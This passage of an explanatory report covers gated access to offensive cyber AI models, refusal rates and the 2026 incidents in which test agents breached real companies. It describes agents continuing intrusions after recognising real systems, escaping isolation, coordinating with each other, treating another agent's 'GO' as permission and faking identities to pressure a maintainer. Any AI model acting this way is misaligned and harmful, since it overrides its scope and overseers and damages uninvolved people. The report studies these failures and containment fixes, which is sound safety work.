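Anthropic sells one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are identical except for their safeguards, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on 1 September 2026. If a Fable user asks for a penetration test, the safeguards pass the request to one of Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic used the same arrangement in June for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when it gave Mythos to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers through a scheme called Project Glasswing.

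OpenAI trains separate models for offensive work, and its figures show why it thinks removing filters isn't enough. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed advanced requests, such as getting past a login or building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with the filters off under Daybreak Blue, so almost all the refusals came from the model's training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

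Astra shows the same gap. kv.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* reports OpenAI's results from a test of writing working exploits for known flaws in widely used business software, in a controlled environment. Astra refused every task under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of Astra, completed 95%. A defender who has passed OpenAI's checks for the Blue tier still can't use Astra for this kind of work.

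Access rules have changed quickly since the summer. On 1 September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic introduced the three tiers in October, and by December an individual with a paid plan could apply for Defense Access to use Mythos 5.1 or the newer Mythos 5.2. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and plans to extend it to all Daybreak Red customers, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI rated the model "Critical" on its own scale of dangerous capabilities, one level above the previous cyber model's "High" rating.

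The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI also tightened its identity rules for GPT-6 Cyber and added monitoring, including more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour. Some of these measures are aimed at the model more than the customer. An honest, verified tester can still lose control of an agent, as the laboratories themselves did in tests during 2026. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the researcher's scope, and kv.by reports that in one test it left forbidden targets alone 99.93% of the time without extra instructions.

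### Legitimate work that the models refuse

Both companies acknowledge that their safeguards stop honest people. OpenAI writes that its filters "can also block legitimate defensive work", and Anthropic warns that even approved users may be refused work their tier allows. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

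Those rates are much harder to estimate. OpenAI's ordinary model completed 1.5% of the requests and declined or failed to complete the rest, but OpenAI chose requests that it doesn't want ordinary users to get help with. One example asks for a program that decrypts browser cookies, which a tester might need but a thief would also want. The 1.5% therefore shows that the restriction works as designed, not how often it stops honest work. Measuring that would require knowing how many of the people who send such requests are honest.

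Anthropic's figure has a different weakness, which is that it lacks a baseline. The company says Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from its cyber safeguards with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, but it doesn't say how many there were before. A tester would still be exasperated if interventions fell from ten per session to four, but a fall from one in a hundred sessions to one in 250 would hardly matter. Part of the improvement also comes from a policy change, as Anthropic now lets Fable users look for software flaws, which its safeguards used to restrict. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

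Passing the checks can make a large difference to a tester's work. OpenAI quotes Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, as saying that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't managed in weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose the customer and the quotation, so this isn't evidence of a typical result. But if his account is even roughly right, testers who fail the checks are at a serious disadvantage compared with those who pass.

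### Small firms, independent researchers and the choice of defenders

Anthropic's rules are easier for small firms to meet than a demand for a famous accreditation would be, but they still favour established applicants. A new firm can't meet the one-year rule, however good its testers are, and would need one of the other proofs. A tester who works alone can't apply for Red Team Access, whatever her record. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays, so the wait could last as long as a short contract.

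The student who tested the refund assistant could apply for Defense Access with a photo ID and a paid account, because it is open to individual researchers and bug bounty hunters. She couldn't use it for a penetration test of the shop. OpenAI does let individuals apply for Daybreak Red, although it offered GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers first.

Many important programs depend on volunteers who have neither a security department nor a budget for one. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that restricted access protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the maintainers of the open-source software those companies rely on face automated searches for flaws. AI companies have partly addressed this. Anthropic lists open-source maintainers among the people who can apply for Defense Access, and OpenAI says it is using its own computing power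 to find and patch flaws in open-source projects for free. But OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch's figures in The Vanguard USA. Maintainers can't run searches of that size themselves, so they depend on OpenAI to choose their project.

The companies also differ on who counts as a defender. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they may pass capabilities on or repurpose them. It also considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over access, so an honest firm may be refused because of where it operates. OpenAI, by contrast, advertises its work with a military alliance. Its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes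 access for NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and support for a NATO exercise in which participants built AI agents for cyber operations.

Both policies are defensible, and Anthropic's doesn't rule out every government customer. But "defender" is partly a political category, since a state's cyber agency protects hospitals while another department of the same state may break into foreign networks. Two private companies decide who counts as a defender for everyone who wants their best tools. The US government helps review Anthropic's top tier, which adds some public authority but may not reassure a power company in a country the US distrusts.

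Anthropic's "sole discretion" is open to the same criticism as an owner's, except that Anthropic has little reason to hide flaws in the payment system of a shop it has never dealt with, and it earns money from approvals. It is more likely to err by refusing unfamiliar applicants, because a bad approval can cause a public scandal, while a three-person firm that is wrongly refused can attract little attention. An independent appeals process would help, as would a body that checks testers once for all model suppliers, much as Longpre and colleagues proposed for research access.

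### Whether open-weight models make the checks pointless

An attacker who fails the checks can still download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, run and modify. He can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't monitor how he uses it or take it back. The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers told TechCrunch the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models. If open models were as good as the restricted ones, identity checks would burden only honest people.

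In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from jobs for technical people without security experience to jobs for experts. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind.

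The institute also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. From these results, AISI estimates the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Even seven months understates how far behind DeepSeek V4-Pro is, since it did worse in the network attack than a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't among the leaders even when it was released.

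CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2 had similar cyber abilities to Opus 4.6, a four-month-old Anthropic model. AISI had found the same match on the short tasks. This agreement makes the lower figure more credible, but neither result shows how long the gap will last. The two open models matched systems from before the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded. AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, so the tests didn't show that any of the models could break into a well-guarded company.

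If the gap had stayed the same, open models as capable as Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November 2026, and ones as capable as GPT-6 Cyber would follow between March and June 2027. AISI calls this gap a "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed models before others get the same abilities without safeguards.

A few months helps only if defenders use the time, and some have. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity, and that Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software on MikroTik's network routers. MikroTik issued fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already seen. In a review of 27 software projects with several AI models, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88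 possible flaws they assessed.

A fix doesn't protect people until they install it. Firefox updates itself on most computers, but a small office may run the same router software for years. Publishing a fix can also help an attacker with an open model, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Delaying attackers therefore helps most with software that updates quickly and least with neglected equipment, which many attackers target first.

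The objection is right that identity checks can't keep these abilities from attackers permanently, but that doesn't make the checks useless now. An attacker using a model from last winter has a worse tool and must do more of the work himself. The checks' benefit shrinks as the gap between open and restricted models narrows, while the burden on refused testers stays the same, so a rule that made sense with a ten-month gap may not make sense with a two-month one. The companies should be more willing to relax restrictions on a task once open models can do it well.

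### The figures that would settle it

The argument turns on a few quantities that companies could count and mostly don't publish. An invented example shows why they matter. Suppose 100,000 people ask a model for offensive help, and a check turns away 90% of attackers and 10% of honest testers:

| Share of attackers among those asking | Attackers turned away | Honest testers turned away |
| --- | --- | --- |
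| 1% | 900 | 9,900 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 9,000 |

When attackers are more common, the same check refuses one tester for each attacker it stops, instead of eleven. People who disagree about how common attackers are will therefore disagree about the check, even if they agree on how accurate it is.

Published misuse cases such as GTG-1002 show that some attackers falsely claim authorisation, but not what share of such claims are false. Anthropic published another misuse report in September 2026, and Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software and the groups behind it, lists several dozen labelled groups under that report. Those groups are only the attackers a company caught, and there is no count of honest users to compare them with. It would help more to know how many of the accounts that claimed authorisation did so falsely, and whether companies withdraw access from verified accounts less often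 than they ban unverified ones. If verified accounts were used in serious attacks about as often as others, the identity check would be failing at its main purpose.

To measure refusals, an independent body could collect requests from real tests that the system owners confirm they authorised, run them through each tier, and count how many the models decline. The companies could also publish how many applicants they reject, by firm size and country, and how many of those they accept on a second attempt. A high refusal rate for confirmed tests by small firms would show that the critics were right, even if the checks also stopped attackers.

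Researchers could test whether the delay created by identity checks protects users. For each flaw that restricted models found in 2026, they could record when most users had installed the fix, then give the unpatched code to each new open-weight model until one finds the same flaw unaided. The delay is protecting users if most have usually installed the fix by then, and is too short if they usually haven't.

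## When an authorised test reaches systems outside its scope

A tester with a signed scope can still lose control of an agent she is using. Suppose the shop's tester tells an agent to attack the copy of the refund assistant, and someone has left that copy connected to the internet. The agent finds a real shop with a similar name and breaks into it instead. The tester meant to stay within her scope, but the second shop had not agreed to a test.

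In 2026, four AI developers and a British government institute reported that agents had acted against outsiders during tests of how well a model could attack practice systems. The problem was still a lack of permission, since the outsiders knew nothing about the tests and nobody had asked them. But permission may not be enough to keep such a test within scope, because an agent doesn't sign the scope agreement or risk prosecution for breaching it.

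### Anthropic's models at Irregular

Irregular, a security company, runs practice networks on which developers test models before release. In a typical exercise, a model receives a fictional story and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The developer authorises the test and Irregular provides the target, so together they can consent to everything the model is supposed to attack.

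Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three exercises in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and another company had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The prompt also set no limits on where to look for the flag. The models had been through their usual safety training but ran without the filters that Anthropic puts around its public products.

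The most serious case began with a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target and attacked the real company. It took login credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

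In another exercise, Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet was "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

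The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the machine as real and unrelated to the exercise.

The first two organisations that Anthropic contacted hadn't noticed anything. The company found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That ratio is a poor measure of how often a model will attack outsiders when it gets stuck, because a model that can reach its practice target has little reason to look elsewhere.

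### OpenAI, Meta and Google at the same firm

OpenAI had a similar case at Irregular. Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, quotes the company's explanation that a fictional target's name matched a real domain and its model exploited the real website by mistake.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on 7 August that Meta's AI had also compromised an outside organisation during testing with Irregular. Meta had agreed to a test of its own model, but that gave neither company the right to enter someone else's systems. The developers blamed a "misconfiguration" at Irregular, which replied that this wasn't a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action".

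Google's case dates from May but became public in September. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Gemini guessed the password to a service run by a company with the same name as the fictional target. In two other tests, it used credentials it had found online to enter the systems of two more companies. Google says the model stopped each time once it was clear the systems were real. Google made sure the three firms knew, but decided it didn't need to tell the public because the model had done no damage.

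Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Google compared the episode to a "bug bounty" programme. The comparison is poor, because in a bug bounty the owner invites people to look for flaws, and these three owners had invited nobody. Google has a better argument under the good-faith conditions, since the model stopped and the owners eventually heard about it. But Google learned of the intrusions only in late July, so the reporting was not prompt.

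Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said "the model acted appropriately". Jack Cable, who runs the security start-up Corridor, objected that models were going outside their bounds and "doing actual cyberattacks". Stopping was better than carrying on, but the model had already logged in to strangers' systems.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, had no part in the test that led to its breach in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI was using its own research systems to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The Irish Times also links Irregular to this breach, but OpenAI's account does not describe the firm as involved.

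Irregular had left a connection open by accident, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment meant to isolate them, using a service OpenAI had provided for installing software. The agents also used the service to exchange messages, although they were supposed to be working separately.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took production credentials. OpenAI's technical report adds that they downloaded four private code repositories and copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. They also used an exposed account belonging to a customer of another company, which the report doesn't name. They took over someone's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and nobody affected by these actions had agreed to them.

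Some agents questioned in their written reasoning whether they had permission. One noted that its task was to exploit the assigned target, "not external HF", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although no person had authorised it to do so. Other agents declined to take part.

OpenAI thinks impossible tasks were a major cause. Its models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that couldn't solve a task within the rules kept looking for other ways to succeed.

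OpenAI also had more warning than Anthropic or Google. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced a security alert to the same evaluation, but OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. Staff closed the routes they knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before the main intrusion.

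Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) independently checked part of this account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their review covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the May warnings and OpenAI's response after discovering the breach. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, OpenAI has since revealed that in May its agents hacked RubyGems, a community-run service for sharing code.

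### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access because real attackers use the internet and the agents needed to download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as its arrangements with them allowed. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

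| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because the public versions of the models have filters. They are also unreliable estimates for this test, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort. Errors in some prompts also made the task appear impossible without leaving its intended scope. These errors don't explain every case, since agents also left that scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

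In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because somebody was alert. The maintainer still had to deal with a deceptive stranger who was part of a government test. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the agents' activity had broken its terms of service.

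### When people found out

The time between an intrusion and its discovery ranged from hours to months:

| Test | Outside systems affected | Testers discovered it | Public learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic at Irregular | From April | 24 July, in a review of old records | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Google at Irregular | May | Late July, when Irregular told Google | 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked |
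| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Main intrusion 11–13 July | 20 July, after an alert the day before | 16 July from Hugging Face, and 21 July from OpenAI |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July, after a security alert | Early August, from AISI |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself but didn't know who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had already gone to law enforcement. Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and the same disclosure led Irregular to tell Google. Without that disclosure, several of the affected companies might never have learned that anyone had been in their systems.

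### A scoping error, or limits that don't bind

Irregular attributes the incidents to an ordinary human mistake. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that the firm normally checks whether a fictional company's name belongs to a real one. Anthropic likewise considers its cases closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of the model's training. A human contractor could also have attacked the wrong company if her scope document had named it.

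That explains how the models reached real companies, but it is a less convincing explanation of what they did next. Anthropic admits that a human participant who went to the lengths Mythos 5 did would probably have realised that the exercise had become real. Opus 4.7 carried on in all four runs, whereas a contractor who found live customer data would probably ring the client, because she could lose her job and perhaps her liberty.

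Irregular's faulty set-up contributed to the trouble all four developers had there, so their cases are not independent evidence. The Hugging Face and AISI cases are stronger evidence that agents will leave their task even when mistaken identity doesn't explain it. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* warns against treating these two cases as the same problem. OpenAI's agents broke out of their environment, while AISI's used a permitted connection for unapproved purposes.

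Hardly any of these agents had clear written limits, so the cases are little evidence that such limits can't bind an autonomous tester. Anthropic's prompt contained a false statement about the network and didn't put any system off limits. AISI hadn't told its agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't thought this necessary. The agent that paused before attacking Hugging Face inferred a limit from its task. The cases do show that agents don't reliably apply the unwritten limits that a human professional would.

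Clear instructions probably help a lot. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's usual system instructions and surrounding software could make them more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software. GPT-6 Cyber has a 99.93% record of leaving forbidden targets alone. Even if that were a rate per run, a developer with as many runs as Anthropic reviewed would still expect about 99 violations.

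A written scope records what the owner agreed to, but it can't be the only thing keeping an agent within it. A tester who uses an agent to attack the shop's test copy should block the agent's access to everyone else's systems, just as the shop removes the payment credentials from that copy.

### Who is responsible when nobody intended the intrusion

Prosecutors would have a hard time charging the staff who ran these tests with hacking. The main US hacking offence requires intent, and the UK one requires knowledge. A tester who believed the network was sealed would seem to lack both, even if a court treated the agent as her tool.

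The affected companies could more naturally base a claim on carelessness, arguing that the testers failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable danger. This argument gets stronger with each warning. In April, Anthropic could say it had no reason to expect an open connection. OpenAI would find it harder to say that July's intrusion was unforeseeable, because its staff had already seen agents reach the internet and had restarted the evaluations after an outage the agents caused.

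Responsibility should depend largely on who controlled what. Irregular chose the fictional names and ran the networks. The developers chose to run their models without filters, wrote or approved the prompts, and could have read the records sooner. OpenAI and AISI had no contractor to share responsibility with. AISI accepts that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

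A contract can settle whether Irregular or its client pays, but it can't take away the rights of a company that never signed it. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a useful attitude to repairs but not an admission of legal liability. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, but he was not addressing who should bear the cost.

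By December 2026, no court or regulator appeared to have published a finding on who was legally responsible for any of these intrusions. Google notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that Anthropic and OpenAI pause development, arguing that the companies could no longer control their models.

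### What testers changed

Most of the changes are meant to make it technically harder for a test to reach systems outside its scope. OpenAI is restricting outgoing connections from its research systems to a short list of approved destinations. Risky workloads also get two separate layers of network isolation, so that a fault in one shouldn't be enough to let them out. AISI is adding finer network controls to its simulated networks, and its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.

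Irregular defends some use of the internet in tests, arguing that a test without it can be too unrealistic to show what attackers could do with a model after release. Limiting access to a list of permitted destinations is a reasonable compromise, but OpenAI's agents escaped through a service they had permission to use. Testers therefore need to check whether anything on the list could provide a way out.

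Live supervision is meant to catch activity that other safeguards miss. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the unsanctioned activity three days after it began, so the institute is building monitoring that can block an action during a run. OpenAI now requires software to read the reasoning of its more capable models while they use tools in training and evaluations. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The evaluation in June continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it.

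OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after learning about this incident, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch a future one.

The easiest change is to write clearer prompts. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if they had been told in the prompt which systems were in and out of scope. It also plans more continuous monitoring of test records and stricter checks on outside testing firms.

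Developers have been slower to commit to notifying people. In September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting incidents, along with six previously undisclosed examples of model misbehaviour. Its new response plan also covers who coordinates notices to affected parties. Irregular promised faster information-sharing. These commitments are voluntary, and Google's decision not to go public shows how much they leave to a company's judgement. The shop could write a firmer rule into its own scope, requiring the tester to stop the run, keep the logs and tell the system's owner within 24 hours if an agent touches anyone else's system.

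Outsiders can't yet check much of this. The Record quotes a critic who complained that Irregular's statement about its fixes gave no dates and didn't name the people responsible for them. The critic also said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

### How to tell whether the changes are enough

Testers could find out whether written limits work by placing decoys outside the practice network. The decoys would look like strangers' systems but belong to the testers, so attacks on them would harm nobody else. Agents would get the same difficult tasks in every run, but only half the runs would include a clear list of forbidden targets. If agents with the list still attacked the decoys, the instructions would have failed.

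As with the refund assistant, 3,000 independent runs without a failure would still be consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.1%, or about 141 violations in 141,006 runs. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 141,006, a developer would need roughly 420,000 runs without a failure. Testing a model's behaviour therefore can't replace barriers around it.

Barriers also need testing, and their failures may not be independent of the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent tries to leave in one run in 1,000, and the network has a gap in one run in 1,000. If the two were independent, the agent would escape in one run in a million. The real risk could be much higher, because an agent that is trying to leave will search for the gap, as OpenAI's agents did. In a better test, testers would have capable agents look for a way out, with a second sealed barrier behind the one being tested,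 and publish how many succeeded.

The staff who supervise a test need unannounced drills. The testers could stage a breach, time how long the staff on duty take to stop the run, and compare that with how quickly an agent could reach an outside system. A drill would test the decision that people got wrong at OpenAI in June, when the alert worked but they let the evaluation continue.

Independent investigators would have to see the results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to assess whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the causes, work that could take weeks or months. Anthropic and AISI have said they intend to have METR review their incidents. Reviewers should also count the attempts that barriers blocked, because a fall in public reports could mean only that nobody has looked.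 Google's intrusions stayed out of the news for about four months.

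## What testers owe to people who gave no permission

The intrusions of 2026 affected strangers because tests went beyond their scope. A test that stays within its scope and breaks no law can still wrong people who had no say in it. The shop can let a tester attack its refund assistant, but its customers, who gave their details to buy things, never agreed to let her read them. If she publishes her method, thieves may use it against other businesses whose assistants have the same weakness. The tester herself agreed to the job, though perhaps without knowing what she would have to read.

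### Users whose records a test may expose

Conversations with chatbots can be very personal. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) used leaked documents and real prompts to report that people were reading ChatGPT users' chats, which could include sensitive information, to improve OpenAI's models. A tester who reads the shop's chat logs to learn how customers talk is doing much the same thing, although the work Cox describes was not a red-team test.

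Testers have a duty of data minimisation, which means they see, copy and keep no more personal data than the test needs. The simplest way to meet it is to use invented records that resemble real ones (synthetic data). The shop can put a unique marker in each record, such as a street name that exists nowhere else. If that street appears in the wrong account, the tester knows which record leaked and that the model didn't invent the address. Changing the names in real records protects people less, because a complaint about a late wheelchair in a small village may identify the customer even without a name.

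The main objection to invented records is that they are too tidy. Real customers misspell things, paste in old emails and argue across several messages, and some leaks may depend on that mess. Staff can write untidy records based on common problems without copying any one customer, but they won't think of everything, so the shop may still want a few checks on the live assistant.

On a live system, the tester should stop once she has proof of a flaw. If an assistant shows a stranger's order in 22% of conversations, holding 300 conversations to measure the rate would expose about 66 strangers' orders. One is enough to show that the leak exists, and she can measure its frequency on a copy of the system. Sometimes she can show the problem without seeing any records, by counting the rows she could reach. Opus 4.7 did not stop at the first proof when it got into a real company's database during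 Anthropic's tests.

An owner might dismiss a single leaked record as a fluke, which gives the tester a reason to collect more. A hired tester can instead ask the shop's staff, who are already allowed to see customers' orders, to repeat the request. An outsider whom the shop ignores can't do this, so the rule against collecting more records can weaken her evidence when she most needs it.

Deletion is also difficult because one leaked order may leave copies in the tester's screenshots, her traffic logs, the model provider's records and any outside service that scores the replies. The tester and the shop need to list these places before the test, or they will miss some. She should give the shop the order number and the time of the leak before she deletes anything. If she deleted everything first, she could no longer misuse the order, but the customer might never learn that the assistant had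 exposed it.

### Testers who read and write disturbing material

Testing whether a model will write racist propaganda or help someone groom a child is more likely to upset testers than testing refunds, because they have to imagine what an abuser would ask, type it, and read the reply closely enough to judge it. Gillespie and colleagues warn that this can cause "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own moral code.

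Bullying a chatbot may hurt the tester. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real, and still showed some when she communicated only by text. This is good evidence that harming a simulated person can be stressful at the time, but it doesn't show that the stress lasts.

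Much of what both papers say about red-teamers' experience comes from one small study. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22, between June and August 2023. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming. One red-teamer described reading white-supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk, then taking the language back to the team. The researchers found that people who were better at making a model produce harmful output could feel worse about having done so.

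The survey results are milder than the interview accounts. On average, the 67 workers rated their sleep between "fair" and "good", and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People with more weekly exposure slept worse, but the correlation was modest (r = 0.36) and doesn't show that exposure was the cause. Red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on this material, while most people in the full sample spent 30 to 40. The researchers recruited participants through companies and referrals, so they probably missed people who had quit because they couldn't bear the work.

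In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured people's mood immediately before and after a test. Their 20 participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans stereotype as less able than graduates of prestigious universities in the capital. Each spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express that stereotype. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

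The participants' distress rose sharply, by slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes. They also came to think that others saw their group less favourably, although their individual self-esteem didn't measurably change. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heart, and others felt hurt or ashamed. But 14 said the session was too short, and participants described feeling empowered by protecting people like themselves.

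The study had no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from doing a hard task under observation. The researchers had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so an organiser who screens less carefully might see worse reactions. No participant later reported lasting distress, but the researchers didn't measure mood again after the session.

The best evidence on longer-term effects comes from content moderators, who do related work. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied 166 moderators at international contractors and a US sample of 45, which included a comparison group of data labellers and technical-support workers. In both samples, about 26% of moderators scored above the threshold for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) on a questionnaire. Trained interviewers also rated PTSD symptoms as much more severe among the US moderators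 than in the comparison group. Moderators can see hundreds or thousands of disturbing items a day, so these rates probably overstate the risk to someone who red-teams a text model part-time.

Employers can't tell from this research whether to focus on cutting hours or on improving the workplace. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* describes a survey of 160 moderators at a company with about 200. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this survey and an earlier one found that moderators with more exposure generally reported more distress. Their own study found that continuing stress, negative thoughts and a habit of avoiding problems predicted worse symptoms, and that moderators who thought poorly of their workplace culture were more depressed. That last link could also arise because depressed workers judge their workplace more harshly. Gonzalez and Matias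 (2025) conclude in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* that researchers still can't measure reviewers' mental health well enough to evaluate workplace improvements.

Some precautions are easy enough to take anyway. The organisers of a student exercise in *Going PLACES* (2026) warned participants in person about distressing images, let them drop out at any point without consequences, and gave them links to psychological support. Paid workers can't count on even a warning, as *Locating Risk* (2025), which draws on interviews with 23 people who design tasks for crowdworkers, describes a lack of standard procedures or clear guidance on telling workers about the risks. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), based on individual design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 workers and three platform representatives, suggests tools such as filters that adapt to the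 worker. Without a proper warning, a worker who accepts a red-teaming task hasn't really agreed to what it involves.

Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers used it. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who treat unused on-call therapists as proof that an event was safe, because workers may be too ashamed to ask for help or fear for their jobs. They also point out that confidentiality agreements have stopped content workers from speaking about their conditions. An employer should let testers discuss the work with a therapist and colleagues, even if they can't reveal the flaws they found.

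Changing the task may also help. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees liked working from a prepared list of prompts because she could tell herself she hadn't come up with them. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) suggests that testers might feel less strain if they wrote as a fictional third person, but this is still a design idea.

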